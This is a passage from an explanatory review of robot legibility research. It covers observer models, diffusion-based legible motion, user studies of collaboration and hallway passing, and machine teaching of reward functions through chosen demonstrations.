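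The formulas' rankings of the clips correlated with people's rankings at a strength of about 0.5. The method with the strongest correlation includes people's own guesses in its score, so a match was almost guaranteed, and it takes as much work to run as a user study. Among the formulas that don't need people's input, Wallkötter and colleagues recommend one by Bodden and colleagues, which measures how directly the hand is heading for its goal at each moment. That formula ignores every goal except the intended one. Its success is some evidence against the theory that people compare goals, although eight motions are too few to settle the matter.

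The formulas that roboticists had designed for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error, correlated negatively with people's guesses. These formulas penalize long paths, but the longer clips showed more of the motion and made the goal easier to guess. The negative correlation therefore partly reflects how the researchers cut the films. The positive correlations have the same problem, since a formula could do fairly well just by giving higher scores to clips that show more of the motion.

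In another experiment, which tested the effect of viewing angle, 102 people watched the first half of two simulated motions from one of three angles, with four cubes as possible goals. The angle affected how often people guessed the goal correctly, but most of the formulas gave the same score for all three views. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula correlated negatively with people's guesses because it rated the straighter motion as more legible and people did not. With only two motions, one wrong ranking is enough to produce a negative correlation. Wallkötter and colleagues used every formula with its original settings, and tuning might have improved some of them.

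### Learning the observer model

If handwritten formulas match people only moderately, a robot might do better by learning the observer model from people's guesses. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) trains a neural network to do this. The network takes the hand's position relative to a goal and returns a number for how strongly that position suggests the goal. Adding these numbers along a path gives each goal a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make the probabilities match the beliefs in the training examples.

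SLOT-V's network processes one goal at a time, so the robot can use it in scenes with any number of goals. SLOT-V learns only how the observer judges the robot's movements, whereas methods that learn the movements directly usually need retraining for a new scene.

Wallkötter and colleagues made the training examples by labeling 100,000 random simulated motions with four existing formulas instead of people's guesses. On new motions, including some in scenes with more goals than in training, the network reproduced the formulas' judgments with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. T-REX, an inverse reinforcement learning method that the team adapted for comparison, reached 75 to 88 percent.

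These results show that the network can express what the formulas express, but not that it can predict people's guesses, because it had none to learn from. SLOT-V needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80 percent accuracy, and T-REX needed about ten times as many. Wallkötter and colleagues consider even 10,000 too many for people to label by hand, so their method still needs a way to learn from fewer examples or an easier way to collect human judgments.

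### Generating legible motion with diffusion models

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a shift from handwritten costs toward methods that learn from data, including diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to examples. To generate a motion, it starts with noise and removes a little at a time until a plausible motion remains. Roboticists have used such models to replace the planner. All three studies described here judged legibility by computed scores, and none asked people to guess the robot's goal.

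Bronars, Cheng and Xu (2024), in *Legibility Diffuser*, train a model on motions that people made by controlling a robot remotely. The demonstrations include several ways of reaching each goal, some clearer than others. At every step of removing noise, the model estimates the noise $\epsilon$ three times, given the true goal $g^*$, the other goal $g^-$ and no goal at all ($\varnothing$). The robot combines the three estimates:

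$$\bar\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(g^*) - \alpha w\,\epsilon(g^-) - (1-\alpha)\,w\,\epsilon(\varnothing)$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly the combination pushes the robot away from motion typical of the other goal or of no particular goal. The number $\alpha$ divides that push between the two, and Bronars and colleagues got good results when nearly all of it was away from the other goal. The effect resembles Dragan and Srinivasa's comparison of goals, but this method uses only the latest stretch of the motion and needs no cost function.

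A strong push can drive the arm into movements unlike any in its training data, and the arm often fails to recover from them. Bronars and colleagues therefore reduce $w$ as the motion proceeds, which also puts most of the exaggeration at the start, where it is most useful.

In a simulated task with two neighboring blocks, their method scored 1.14 for legibility, on a scale where 1 is the score of the best demonstration in the training data. The same kind of diffusion model without the push scored 0.77. On a real arm, the scores were 0.68 and 0.42 respectively, and both versions reached the correct block 97 percent of the time.

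The method did much worse on a long kitchen task, in which a legible robot should first handle the object that distinguishes its goal from the alternative. In the hardest version it scored 0.26, no better than the average demonstration, while a robot that went straight to the distinguishing object scored 0.73. The demonstrators had always handled the objects in a fixed order, so the data contained no example of the clearer order. The method can favor the most legible behavior in its data but has trouble producing anything more legible.

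The score for the block task adds up the hand's distances from the wrong block, with more weight on the early ones, which is a crude stand-in for an observer. In the two-goal example, a hand that backs away from the table to (0, −2) is 6.08 from goal A, almost twice as far as a hand at (1.5, 2). But it is also 6.08 from goal B, so the modeled observer could not tell which goal it was reaching for. People rarely back away like this when they pick up blocks, which may be why the score gives sensible results on this task.

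A robot may not always need to be as legible as possible. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (October 2025), Shi, Grislain and colleagues present *Legibility Modulator*, a system with a setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous motion to 1 for the most legible. To train it, they generated many curved paths and ranked them with a simple observer model, in which a goal becomes more likely the closer the robot's hand is to it compared with the other goals. One diffusion model learned to draw a path for a given setting, and another learned to turn the path into robot movements.

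At its most legible setting, Legibility Modulator roughly matched Legibility Diffuser on simulated reaching tasks. On one three-dimensional task, their distance scores were 3.88 and 3.85, compared with 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion model. As the researchers raised the setting, the motions became steadily more legible, as measured by the observer model that had ranked the training paths. People might not perceive the steps as even. The researchers call a setting of 0 "maximally predictable", but it is the middle of the ranking, so whether it gives the path people expect depends on which paths are in the training data.

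*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, March 2026) describes a robot that chooses when to exaggerate its motion. The method leaves an existing diffusion model unchanged and adds two small networks that steer it. One learns from the most legible fifth of the demonstrations, and the other from the most efficient fifth. The robot computes an ellipse that stretches from its current position to around the goal. If another goal falls inside the ellipse, the robot uses the legible style, and otherwise it takes the efficient path.

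They compared this method with an ordinary diffusion model and with their own reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser, whose official code was not available. The table gives their results for a simulated arm reaching for a block. Higher numbers are better, and "distance" is the hand's weighted distance from the wrong block.

| Method | Ambiguous scene: distance | Ambiguous scene: efficiency | Clear scene: distance | Clear scene: efficiency |
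|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Style-conditioned model | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the style-conditioned model's path passed somewhat closer to the wrong block but was much shorter. In clear scenes, the model was the most efficient of the three. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also combine distance and efficiency into a single score. On that score, their method came a close second in ambiguous scenes, with 0.58 against 0.61 for Legibility Diffuser, and was well ahead in clear ones, with 0.74 against 0.43. The score gives more weight to efficiency when the goals are farther apart, so it favors a robot that switches styles as theirs does.

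The method also worked on a real arm, taking about five seconds to compute a motion. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues describe the ellipse as a simple geometric substitute for the observer's uncertainty, and they leave tests with people to future work. Those tests would need to check whether observers are confused when another goal lies inside the ellipse, and whether they recognize the robot's goal soon enough when it doesn't exaggerate its motion.

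## What legible motion does for people who share a task or a space

In most of the tests described so far, people watched a robot, often on video, and guessed its goal. Someone who works or walks beside a robot has to act on that guess while the robot is still moving. They may hesitate or look again before they act, and they may not need to know the robot's goal at all.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

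In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) asked 18 people to fill tea orders with HERB, the two-armed robot from the experiment with three characters. For each order, the person had to work out which colored cup HERB was reaching for and gather the matching ingredients from color-coded bins.

Each participant worked with the predictable and legible motions already described and with a third kind, functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. HERB planned functional motion by trying random arm positions until they formed a collision-free path, so the arm could twist and seem to be heading for the wrong cup. The researchers generated several such paths and used the least legible, so the functional motion in this study was close to a worst case. All three motions took the same time.

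Each round had four orders. Participants knew that HERB would take the two front cups first and then the two back ones, so they had to infer the cup only for the first and third orders. The front cups stood far apart, while the back cups were closer together and farther from the robot. The main comparison used the third order, when HERB reached for one of the back cups. The researchers measured coordination time, from the start of HERB's movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients.

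Legible motion cut coordination time by 33 percent compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. The two motions worked equally well for the widely spaced front cups. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either.

The head start did not clearly speed up the tea-making. Fifteen participants finished the third order faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the difference in average total time was not significant (p = 0.27), though a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest improvement. In the video recordings, some participants guessed the cup early but then glanced back at the robot to check, so they took longer over the ingredients.

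Participants' opinions were also mixed. Twelve preferred the legible motion overall, and it did significantly better than predictable motion when they had to choose the fastest, easiest and best. But their ratings of the two for fluency, trust, safety and other qualities did not differ significantly. Functional motion scored lower than both on every scale, mainly because people found it hard to coordinate with. Few seemed to feel unsafe, but some suspected a purpose behind the random twists, and one said the robot "tricked me".

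The participants also tended to rate the legible motion as the more predictable one, although HERB had moved predictably in their practice round. Some called the direct reach "inefficient" or wrongly thought it had first headed for the other cup. In an online follow-up, 16 people who only compared the motions with their expectations chose the direct reach about 70 percent of the time. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who need to coordinate with a robot come to see the motion that makes coordination easier as the one they would have expected. If so, questionnaires are a poor way to tell legibility from predictability once people are working with the robot.

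Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), describes the task as contrived, since the researchers designed it to make motion matter. Four orders are also too few to show how people adapt. With practice, they would learn to read the robot's ordinary motion and need less exaggeration. They would still need some, because certain situations are ambiguous however well people know their partner. People are thoroughly familiar with human movement and still exaggerate their own when they work together.

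### Crowded tables

Legible motion helped with the tea because two cups stood close together, but more crowding does not necessarily make it more useful. Dragan notes that legible motion has little advantage over predictable motion as scenes become more complex. An object with neighbors on every side presents the same problem as the middle goal in the earlier example.

Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, tested legible motion in a crowded scene with real robots. Their 40 participants watched the robot in person but did not share the task. A Baxter robot reached for one of five objects in a row, or one of 20 crowded together, and stopped partway. Participants then ranked their guesses about its target.

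The researchers measured clutter by how far the arrangement of objects departed from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Their score, $e^{-D}$, is 1 for an even spread and approaches 0 as the objects bunch together. The row of five scored 1.0 and the crowded table scored 0.06.

The robot used two planners. One came from Bodden and colleagues, whose formula had done well in the comparison by Wallkötter and colleagues. The other was new and treated the scene as a field of forces in which the target pulled the hand and every other object pushed it away. The pushes depended on the clutter score and on how close each object was to the straight path.

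With both planners, people's guesses were much farther from the right object on the crowded table. The two planners did about equally well with five objects, but the new one did significantly better on the crowded table. A test on a tidy table can therefore miss a difference that matters on a crowded one. The crowded table had more objects and less even spacing, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

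The researchers also didn't include a plain, efficient reach for comparison, so the results show that one legible planner beat another in clutter, but not that either beat ordinary motion. Many participants found sharp turns confusing, and many recommended straight lines.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

At the tea station, the person needed to know the robot's goal. A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway usually knows where it is going, since there are only two ends, but needs to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis tested whether a robot should reveal its destination or its passing side.

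The researchers built a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long in their laboratory. Each of 45 participants walked back and forth, placing stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot traveled the opposite way at up to 0.33 m per second. Each participant completed five trials, one for each of the robot's strategies, and crossed the hallway six times per trial.

All five strategies used the same kind of controller. Twenty times a second, it compared 250 possible paths for the next three seconds, scoring them for progress, safety and, in four of the strategies, how well they conveyed the robot's intent:

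- **Destination:** The robot made clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- **Fixed side:** The robot signaled a passing side that the researchers had assigned at random.
- **Adaptive side:** The robot predicted which side the person would take and signaled the other one.
- **Social Momentum:** The robot tracked how it and the person were starting to move around each other, and exaggerated whichever way of passing was emerging.
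- **No signal:** The robot only made progress and avoided collisions.

For the first three strategies, the modeled pedestrian's belief in an intent follows the familiar exponential rule, with a cost based on distance and with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. Some invented numbers show why it matters whether the intent is a destination or a passing side. If the robot is 2 m from the end of the hallway it is heading for and $\lambda$ is 0.2 m, the modeled pedestrian is more than 99.9 percent sure of the destination, whether the robot is on the center line or 0.5 m to the right of it. To represent the passing sides, the researchers placed an imaginary goal to the left and right of the hallway's end. If each goal is 0.5 m from the center line, the pedestrian's belief in each side is 50 percent when the robot is on that line. Moving 0.5 m to the right raises the belief in the right side to about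 77 percent.

A robot designed only to reveal its destination therefore has no reason to step aside. In the experiment, the robot kept to a narrow path toward the end of the hallway, and participants complained that it "ignored my location".

| Strategy | Competence rating (1–9) | Conflict resolved before closest approach (seconds) | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
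| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

People also walked more smoothly with all three side-signaling strategies than with the destination strategy or no signal. Their average acceleration, which reflects how abruptly they changed speed, was significantly lower. The destination strategy was more frustrating and more mentally and physically demanding than the two strategies that adapted to the person.

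Adapting the side improved people's opinions of the robot more clearly than it improved their walking. Participants rated both adaptive strategies as more competent and less likely to end in a collision than the fixed side, and they felt less discomfort with the adaptive-side robot. Acceleration did not differ significantly between the fixed and adaptive strategies. Some people noticed that the fixed-side robot was not responding to them, and one said it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

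Passing on the side people customarily use does not seem to be enough for smooth walking. Across all strategies, the robot and the person passed on that side in 69 percent of encounters. The two strategies that signaled no side had the highest rates, 81 percent for the destination strategy and 76 percent with no signal, but both did poorly. The fixed-side robot used the customary side only about half the time and still made for smoother walking, which suggests that an early signal helps even when the side is unconventional. With the adaptive strategies, the robot signals its side and makes room for the person in the same movement, so the benefit could come from either.

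Other measures showed no significant differences, including how much people turned unnecessarily, how much effort they reported, and how quickly they felt they could tell where the robot wanted to go. The wording of that last question, the study's direct measure of perceived legibility, may partly explain the result, because the question was about the robot's destination, which was never in doubt.

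Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for signs of legibility in the recorded movements. At each moment, they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current velocity. They counted a conflict as resolved once this predicted distance reached 0.8 m and stayed there. At the speeds in the study, the 1.63 seconds for Social Momentum corresponds to roughly 2.3 m of hallway still between the person and the robot, compared with about 10 cm for the destination strategy.

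The researchers interpret an early resolution as a sign that the person understood the robot early, but it can also occur because the robot stepped aside early, which increases the predicted distance even if the person notices nothing. The last column of the table shows that the robots with the earliest resolutions generally did more of the avoiding. The measure is therefore good evidence of smoother coordination, but weaker evidence of what people inferred. The researchers also chose it after seeing no difference in the questionnaire results.

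### Pedestrians who are not paying attention

Observer models usually assume that the person is watching the robot. In the exponential rule, a larger $\lambda$ can represent a distracted observer, whose beliefs change less after the same movement. If $\lambda$ is 1 m instead of 0.2 m in the hallway example, the robot's move to the right raises the observer's belief in that side to only 56 percent.

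In a second study, another 45 people did the sticker task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The conditions were Social Momentum, the adaptive side and no signal. The researchers compared these participants with the undistracted ones from the first study. The distraction worked, with reported mental demand higher (8.6 versus 4.1 on a 21-point scale) and average walking speed lower (0.96 versus 1.11 m per second).

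Distracted people's ratings did not differ significantly among the three strategies, but some of the effects on movement remained. They accelerated less with both legible strategies than with no signal, although only the difference for Social Momentum was significant. Conflicts ended 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds with no signal, and all these differences were significant.

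All three times were longer than in the first study, even for the robot that sent no signal. Distracted people are unlikely to have understood that robot sooner. The robot also did a larger share of the avoiding in the second study (20 percent with no signal, up from 14 percent), which probably explains part of the increase in times.

The researchers predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this. Social Momentum's advantage in acceleration seemed larger among people who walked faster, although the overall test for a difference by walking speed and distraction was not significant. Legible motion may still guide people who barely notice it, perhaps because they react to movement at the edge of their vision. A robot that gets out of the way early may equally help everyone. A faster robot might be a harder test, since people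 could safely ignore one moving at 0.33 m per second.

### Which part of the intent to convey

Designers supply the list of possible intents that an observer model uses. The destination strategy clearly conveyed something pedestrians already knew. To choose a useful list, designers have to ask what the other person must decide next. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people had to step in when an arm headed for the wrong hole. A supervisor in that role needs to know the arm's target, but someone taking an object from a robot needs to know how to grasp it.

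Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, studied handovers from a robot to a person in virtual reality. A simulated arm brought a peg forward in 1.2 seconds and turned it to the angle at which the person had to pick it up. It held the peg there for about half a second. The arm turned the peg either before moving forward, during the first half of the movement, during the second half, or throughout.

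When the arm turned the peg in the second half, people took longer to reach it than in any other condition. They also picked it up less often than when the arm turned it beforehand or throughout. The arm finished no sooner when it turned the peg throughout than when it turned it late, but turning it throughout gave people an early indication of the final angle. The analysis was exploratory and left out five of the 24 participants, who had missed more than half of their pickups.

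Sometimes the useful information is what the robot believes about the person. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a person steers a robot arm with a game controller while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. If the help is ambiguous, the person cannot tell whether the robot has guessed correctly and has to keep steering. The robot therefore scores each possible movement $a$ by how much better it fits the guessed goal $\theta^*$ than the most easily confused alternative:

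$$\log P(a \mid \theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} P(a \mid \theta)$$

It weighs this score against progress toward the object, and takes more control when it is confident and close to the goal.

In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which goal the robot had inferred. People answered correctly in 54 percent of trials with ordinary help, 96 percent with moderately legible help and 99 percent with highly legible help. Highly legible help did not improve their ratings of the collaboration further, and some found the robot too assertive.

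In an experiment with a real robot arm and two boxes 8 cm apart, 15 people put 27 percent less effort into steering when the robot's help was legible, but the task took 12 percent longer. Unlike the tea experiment, this one found large gains in people's ratings. The rating for collaboration, for example, rose from 5.3 to 8.2 out of 10.

Motion may not be the best way to convey what a person needs to know. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. People were right about 14 percent of the time without a signal, 44 percent when the robot leaned or gestured with its body, and 88 percent when a display on the robot named the action. Body movements made people more accurate but slightly less confident than no signal did. The researchers had not optimized those movements for legibility,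 and text probably has an advantage in a video because viewers can give the display their full attention.

A person steering a robot arm has less attention for a display, which is one reason to convey the robot's belief through motion. The studies of shared control did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion should make such a mistake easier to notice, but the robot would also be taking more control just when the person needed to overrule it.

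## Teaching a reward function through chosen examples

Legible motion shows people something about a robot's current action, such as which cup it is reaching for or on which side it will pass. People who live or work with a robot also need to predict what it will do in situations they have never seen it handle. They therefore need some understanding of its objective, meaning the weights it applies in every situation, which a single motion seldom reveals.

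### Why one motion is rarely enough

An observer usually has a short list of possible goals, and almost any motion reveals the right one by the time it ends. Reward weights are harder to infer because they can take any value, and a motion gives information only about the trade-offs the robot has to make in that situation. On the empty highway in the earlier example, the feature "closeness to other cars" is zero along every path the car could take, so its weight doesn't affect which path is best. The car's path is therefore equally likely under a cautious and an aggressive reward function, and the passenger's belief doesn't change.

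Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), treats legibility as one case of a more general problem. The robot looks for behavior $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ that maximizes $P(\theta^* \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n)$, where $\theta^*$ describes what people should learn about the robot. In legible motion, $\theta^*$ is a goal, and the robot exaggerates its motion in whatever situation it is in. To convey an objective, Huang's robot instead chooses the situation and then behaves exactly as it normally would. Exaggeration would be risky here because the observer uses the motion to judge how much weight the robot gives each feature. If a car braked harder than its weights called for in order to look cautious, the passenger would learn the wrong weights.

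Huang illustrates this with a robot on a small grid that has a dark blue destination, a light blue destination and some gray squares. The observer knows that one destination is worth 10 and the other 1, but not which, and that entering a gray square either subtracts 10 or has no effect. If the robot starts next to the dark blue square and steps in, the observer learns nothing about the gray squares. If it starts next to the light blue square and walks around the gray squares to reach the dark blue one, the observer learns that dark blue is worth 10 and that entering a gray square subtracts 10.

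### Machine teaching

In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows what the learner should end up believing designs the best training data to teach it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the advantage with a threshold between 0 and 1, where every number below it is labeled "negative" and every number above it "positive". A learner who receives random labeled numbers needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A learner who can choose which numbers to have labeled needs about ten, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the threshold is 0.3 needs only two examples, such as 0.2995 and 0.3005.

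The teacher has to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that fits a straight line through the origin. If the learner simply draws the line through the point it is given, one accurate point is enough. But some learning methods deliberately shrink the slope toward zero, and the teacher then has to compensate by placing the point off the true line.

A robot that teaches by demonstration has less freedom in what it shows, since each example must be something it would really do, but a selection of true examples can still mislead people.

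### Behavior equivalence classes

An observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the robot chose its path because no other path scores higher. If $\phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals along a path $\xi$, then a demonstration $\xi^*$ tells the observer that for every alternative $\xi$,

$$\theta^\top \left(\phi(\xi^*) - \phi(\xi)\right) \ge 0$$

Each alternative gives one such inequality. The inequality divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary through zero and keeps one side, called a half-space. The weights that lie in all of these half-spaces form the demonstration's behavior equivalence class, the set of reward functions under which the demonstration would be optimal. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) applies this idea to demonstrations for people, with the example of a robot vacuum that balances path length against distance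 from the furniture.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot whose reward weights are −3 for each mud crossing and −1 for each step, so avoiding one crossing is worth three extra steps. The observer knows that each step lowers the reward but does not know $m$, the number of steps that avoiding one crossing is worth.

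In one demonstration, the direct route crosses mud once, and the way around adds two steps. The robot goes around. Compared with the direct route, it has made one crossing fewer and taken two steps more, so the inequality reads

$$-\theta_{\text{mud}} + 2\,\theta_{\text{step}} \ge 0$$

With a penalty of 1 per step, this means $m \ge 2$. In another scene, the detour adds four steps and the robot walks straight through the mud, so $m \le 4$.

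The observer now knows that $m$ lies between 2 and 4, but that range may still be too wide to predict the robot's behavior. Suppose the direct route crosses mud three times and the way around adds eight steps. The real robot would go around, because it counts three crossings as nine steps. A robot with $m = 2.5$ would walk through the mud, because it counts three crossings as only 7.5 steps. Both robots would have behaved identically in the two demonstrations, so even an observer who reasons perfectly cannot tell which route the real robot will take.

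More scenes with a single crossing would not help. If the robot moves only up, down, left and right on a grid, the lengths of any two routes between the same squares differ by an even number of steps, so the robot can weigh one crossing against a detour of two, four or six steps, but never three. Scenes with three crossings allow finer comparisons. When the robot takes an eight-step detour to avoid all three, the observer learns that $m$ is at least 2.67. When it refuses a ten-step detour, the observer learns that $m$ is at most 3.33.

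Doubling both weights would not change the robot's behavior, so demonstrations can reveal only their ratio. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which also excludes the all-zero reward function. With two weights, the possibilities then form a circle, and a demonstration is more informative the more of the circle it rules out. An observer who knows only that each step lowers the reward starts with half the circle, or 180 degrees. The two-step detour leaves 27 degrees, and the refusal of the four-step detour leaves 13.

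### Choosing the demonstrations

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, turned this kind of measure into a method for choosing demonstrations. Their program draws many random sets of weights and measures the share that fits all the demonstrations so far. It then tries every possible starting position and adds the demonstration that lowers the share the most. This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without planning ahead. Because a demonstration never rules out more when added later than when added earlier, the greedy choice eliminates at least 63 percent as many sets of weights as the best possible group of demonstrations of the same size.

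On one of the maps, a robot preferred a long road of light gray squares to a short road of dark ones. The program started the demonstration where the two roads were almost equally good, so that the robot's choice revealed how large the penalty for dark squares was. Its choice would have revealed little from a position where one road was obviously better. When demonstrations started at random positions, a learning program needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on two of the tasks, and about eight times as many on the other two.

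People rarely choose such examples without advice. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people online to choose demonstrations that would teach a robot one of four tasks. Only five of the 40 who received no advice chose an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 who were told to start where the alternatives were also good. The advice reduced the learner's average uncertainty in every task, but the reduction was significant in only one. Some participants had assumed that the longest path would be the most informative.

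Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program that measures the remaining share of weights can stop too early. Suppose the delivery robot can take a route with two crossings or a six-step detour, and the two are equally good for it. If it demonstrates both, the observer learns that $m$ is exactly 3, but learns nothing about how much the robot values stops at a charging station. The weights that fit the demonstrations form a slice with no thickness, like a sheet of paper in a room, so a random draw will almost never land on it. The program then counts zero remaining weights and stops. Random sampling also works badly when there are many features.

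Brown and Niekum's method needs no such measurement. It starts with the behavior equivalence class of the robot's whole policy, the set of reward functions under which everything the robot does in that environment is optimal. This class is also an intersection of half-spaces, many of them redundant. For example, $m \ge 2$ adds nothing once the list contains $m \ge 2.67$. The method removes the redundant half-spaces, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that accounts for the most half-spaces still on the list, until none are left. This task is an instance of set cover, the standard computer science problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. The method does not try to identify the exact weights, because a learner with any weights in the class, apart from those that give a constant reward, will act as well as the robot in that environment.

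They compared the two methods on 20 random grids with eight features, using demonstrations of a single step. The set-cover method chose about 17 steps on average, took one second, and left a learning program with the wrong action in 0.7 percent of squares. Cakmak and Lopes's method took almost three hours with ten million random draws, yet it stopped after eight or nine steps and left the program with the wrong action in 19 percent of squares.

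The set-cover guarantee applies only to the environment in which the robot gives its demonstrations. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave an ambiguity that matters in another, as the single-crossing scenes did with the mud. Their algorithm first picks environments whose trade-offs complement one another, then demonstrations within them. On simulated grids, it needed about four environments on average, and a program that learned reward weights from them lost no reward in ten environments it had not seen. With the same number of random demonstrations, the program clearly lost reward.

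### What a human learner may do differently

All these results concern programs that reason as the teacher expects. People may consider different alternatives, notice different features, or infer more from an example than the inequalities imply.

The mud inequality came from comparing the detour with the direct route. Standard inverse reinforcement learning generates its alternatives by changing one action and then following the robot's best policy. When the robot has walked through the mud, one such alternative swerves to avoid it and then crosses it anyway, which would not be the best route under any reward function in this example. Lee and colleagues argue that a person who has just seen the robot avoid mud would instead expect another complete detour. They therefore have the robot sample reward functions that the person might currently believe, work out what the person would expect under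 each, and choose the demonstration that differs most from those expectations. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds tests during teaching so the robot can correct its estimate of what the person has understood.

A learner may also be unaware of some of the features, in which case optimal behavior is not always the best demonstration. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives the example of a row of five squares with rewards that rise from left to right. The teacher's optimal policy is to go to the right-hand end and stay near it. A learner who can recognize only the middle square sees the teacher leave it and not come back, which fits going left just as well, and that is the worst thing the learner could do. The teacher can limit the damage by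 moving back and forth between the middle square and the one to its right. This earns less reward, but a learner who gets the direction wrong will at least stay near the middle.

Learners who know that someone is teaching them can infer more from the same example. If the robot could give only one demonstration and chose the two-step detour, a person might reason that a helpful robot with a much larger penalty for mud would have shown a longer detour. Brown and Niekum built a learning program that reasons this way, and it learned faster from well-chosen demonstrations than a program that considered only whether they were optimal. The extra inference is sound only if the teacher chose the examples to be informative.

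### Exact and approximate learners

Huang and colleagues, in the 2017 work on self-driving cars, concentrated on another difference, which is that people cannot judge exactly whether a path is optimal. Their robot models a person who starts with a prior belief about the weights and updates it after each demonstration $\xi_i$:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

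For an exact learner, $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ is 1 if the path is optimal under $\theta$ and 0 if it is not. After the two-step detour, such a learner rules out $m = 1.99$ as firmly as $m = 0$. An approximate learner compares the path the robot took with the path it would have taken under $\theta$, and judges $\theta$ by the distance $d$ between the two. The researchers considered three kinds of distance:

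- **Reward:** how much worse the observed path scores under $\theta$ than the best path.
- **Euclidean:** how far apart the two paths are in space, on average.
- **Strategy:** zero if both paths follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front of another car, and infinite otherwise.

They combined each distance with two ways of updating. The learner either eliminates $\theta$ when $d$ exceeds a tolerance $\tau$, or keeps every $\theta$ and multiplies its probability by $e^{-\lambda d}$. The two updates are equivalent for the strategy distance, which leaves five different approximate models. Combining the reward distance with the exponential update gives the maximum-entropy rule that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers.

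The choice of distance changes what a person would learn about the mud. If $m$ were 1.8, the robot's two-step detour would be only 0.2 steps worse than walking straight through. A learner who compares paths by reward and tolerates differences of up to half a step would therefore keep 1.8 as possible, and after both demonstrations would believe that $m$ lies between 1.5 and 4.5. A learner who compares paths by Euclidean distance might well rule out 1.8, because the detour is far from the straight path.

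The researchers assumed that people can learn from examples but need several, and they chose the values of $\tau$ and $\lambda$ that made each model behave that way. They did not fit these values to data from people.

### The driving study

Huang and colleagues tested the models with a simulated robot car on a three-lane highway. The robot car always started in the middle lane, with one other car nearby. The researchers created 21,216 environments by varying the other car's lane, distance and speed, and whether the robot car had to merge right or drive on. They gave the robot car a fixed reward function with five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. They weighted these features so that the car was not overly cautious.

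In most of the environments, the other car did not get in the way. The other car mattered in three kinds of situations, and the robot car had two possible strategies in each. When the robot car had to merge next to the other car, it could speed up and go in front or slow down and go behind. When the other car was ahead, the robot car could stay behind or change lanes to pass. When the other car was too close behind, the robot car could change lanes or speed up.

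For each learner model, the robot car built a sequence of demonstrations greedily, each time adding the environment that most increased the modeled learner's belief in the true weights. It stopped when no addition helped or the sequence reached ten environments. For the exact learner, it chose a single environment where every other candidate set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different path. In simulation, exact learners also learned the weights perfectly from every other sequence, including a random one, so the choice of examples would hardly matter if people learned this way.

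The researchers then recruited 191 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw the demonstrations for one model, followed by six new situations with four possible paths in each. For each situation, they picked the path that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The confidence rating was added to their score if the answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong.

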